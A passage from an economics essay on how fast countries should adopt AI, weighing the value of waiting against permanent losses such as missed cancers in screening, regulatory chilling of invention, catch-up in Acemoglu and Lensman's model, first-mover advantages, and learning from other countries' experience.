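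In the accounting example, waiting is worth 6 more than automating irreversibly. If delay also caused a permanent loss of more than 6, the country should automate at once. Such losses are easiest to imagine in medicine. A country that screens a million women a year and puts off AI support for five years would miss about 7,000 cancers, if the Swedish result held there. Doctors would find many of these cancers later, but by then some of the women would be too ill to save.

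This is a strong argument against slowing all uses of AI equally, but a weaker one for automating accounting quickly, because a country can automate cancer screening quickly and accounting slowly. A general tax on computing power would slow both. Even the prospect of regulation can discourage useful inventions. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent when it seemed the law might make more companies liable for them.

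A country that slows down alone may also fall behind. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it would do so only until it switched to the new technology, because the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. After waiting ten years, a country would be producing 6 percent less than one that had adopted at the start, or 16 percent less in the faster-growth case, but it would catch up as soon as it switched.

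That may be roughly right for a country that only buys AI, since it would get a better and cheaper product by waiting. It is less likely to be right for one that wants to build AI or sell services that depend on it. Customers and skilled engineers might settle in the countries that moved first, and Arthur's increasing returns could then keep them there. Fear of this could lead every government to regulate less than it would like.

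A country that waits has the advantage of learning from those that automate first. If its neighbours automate their accounting, it can see the results without taking the risk itself. Their experience would be most useful for understanding effects that appear only when a whole economy automates, which trials in a few offices cannot reveal. But if every country waited, there would be no results to learn from. Governments could agree to try AI in different professions and share the results, though each would prefer another country to take the professions that are hardest to rebuild.
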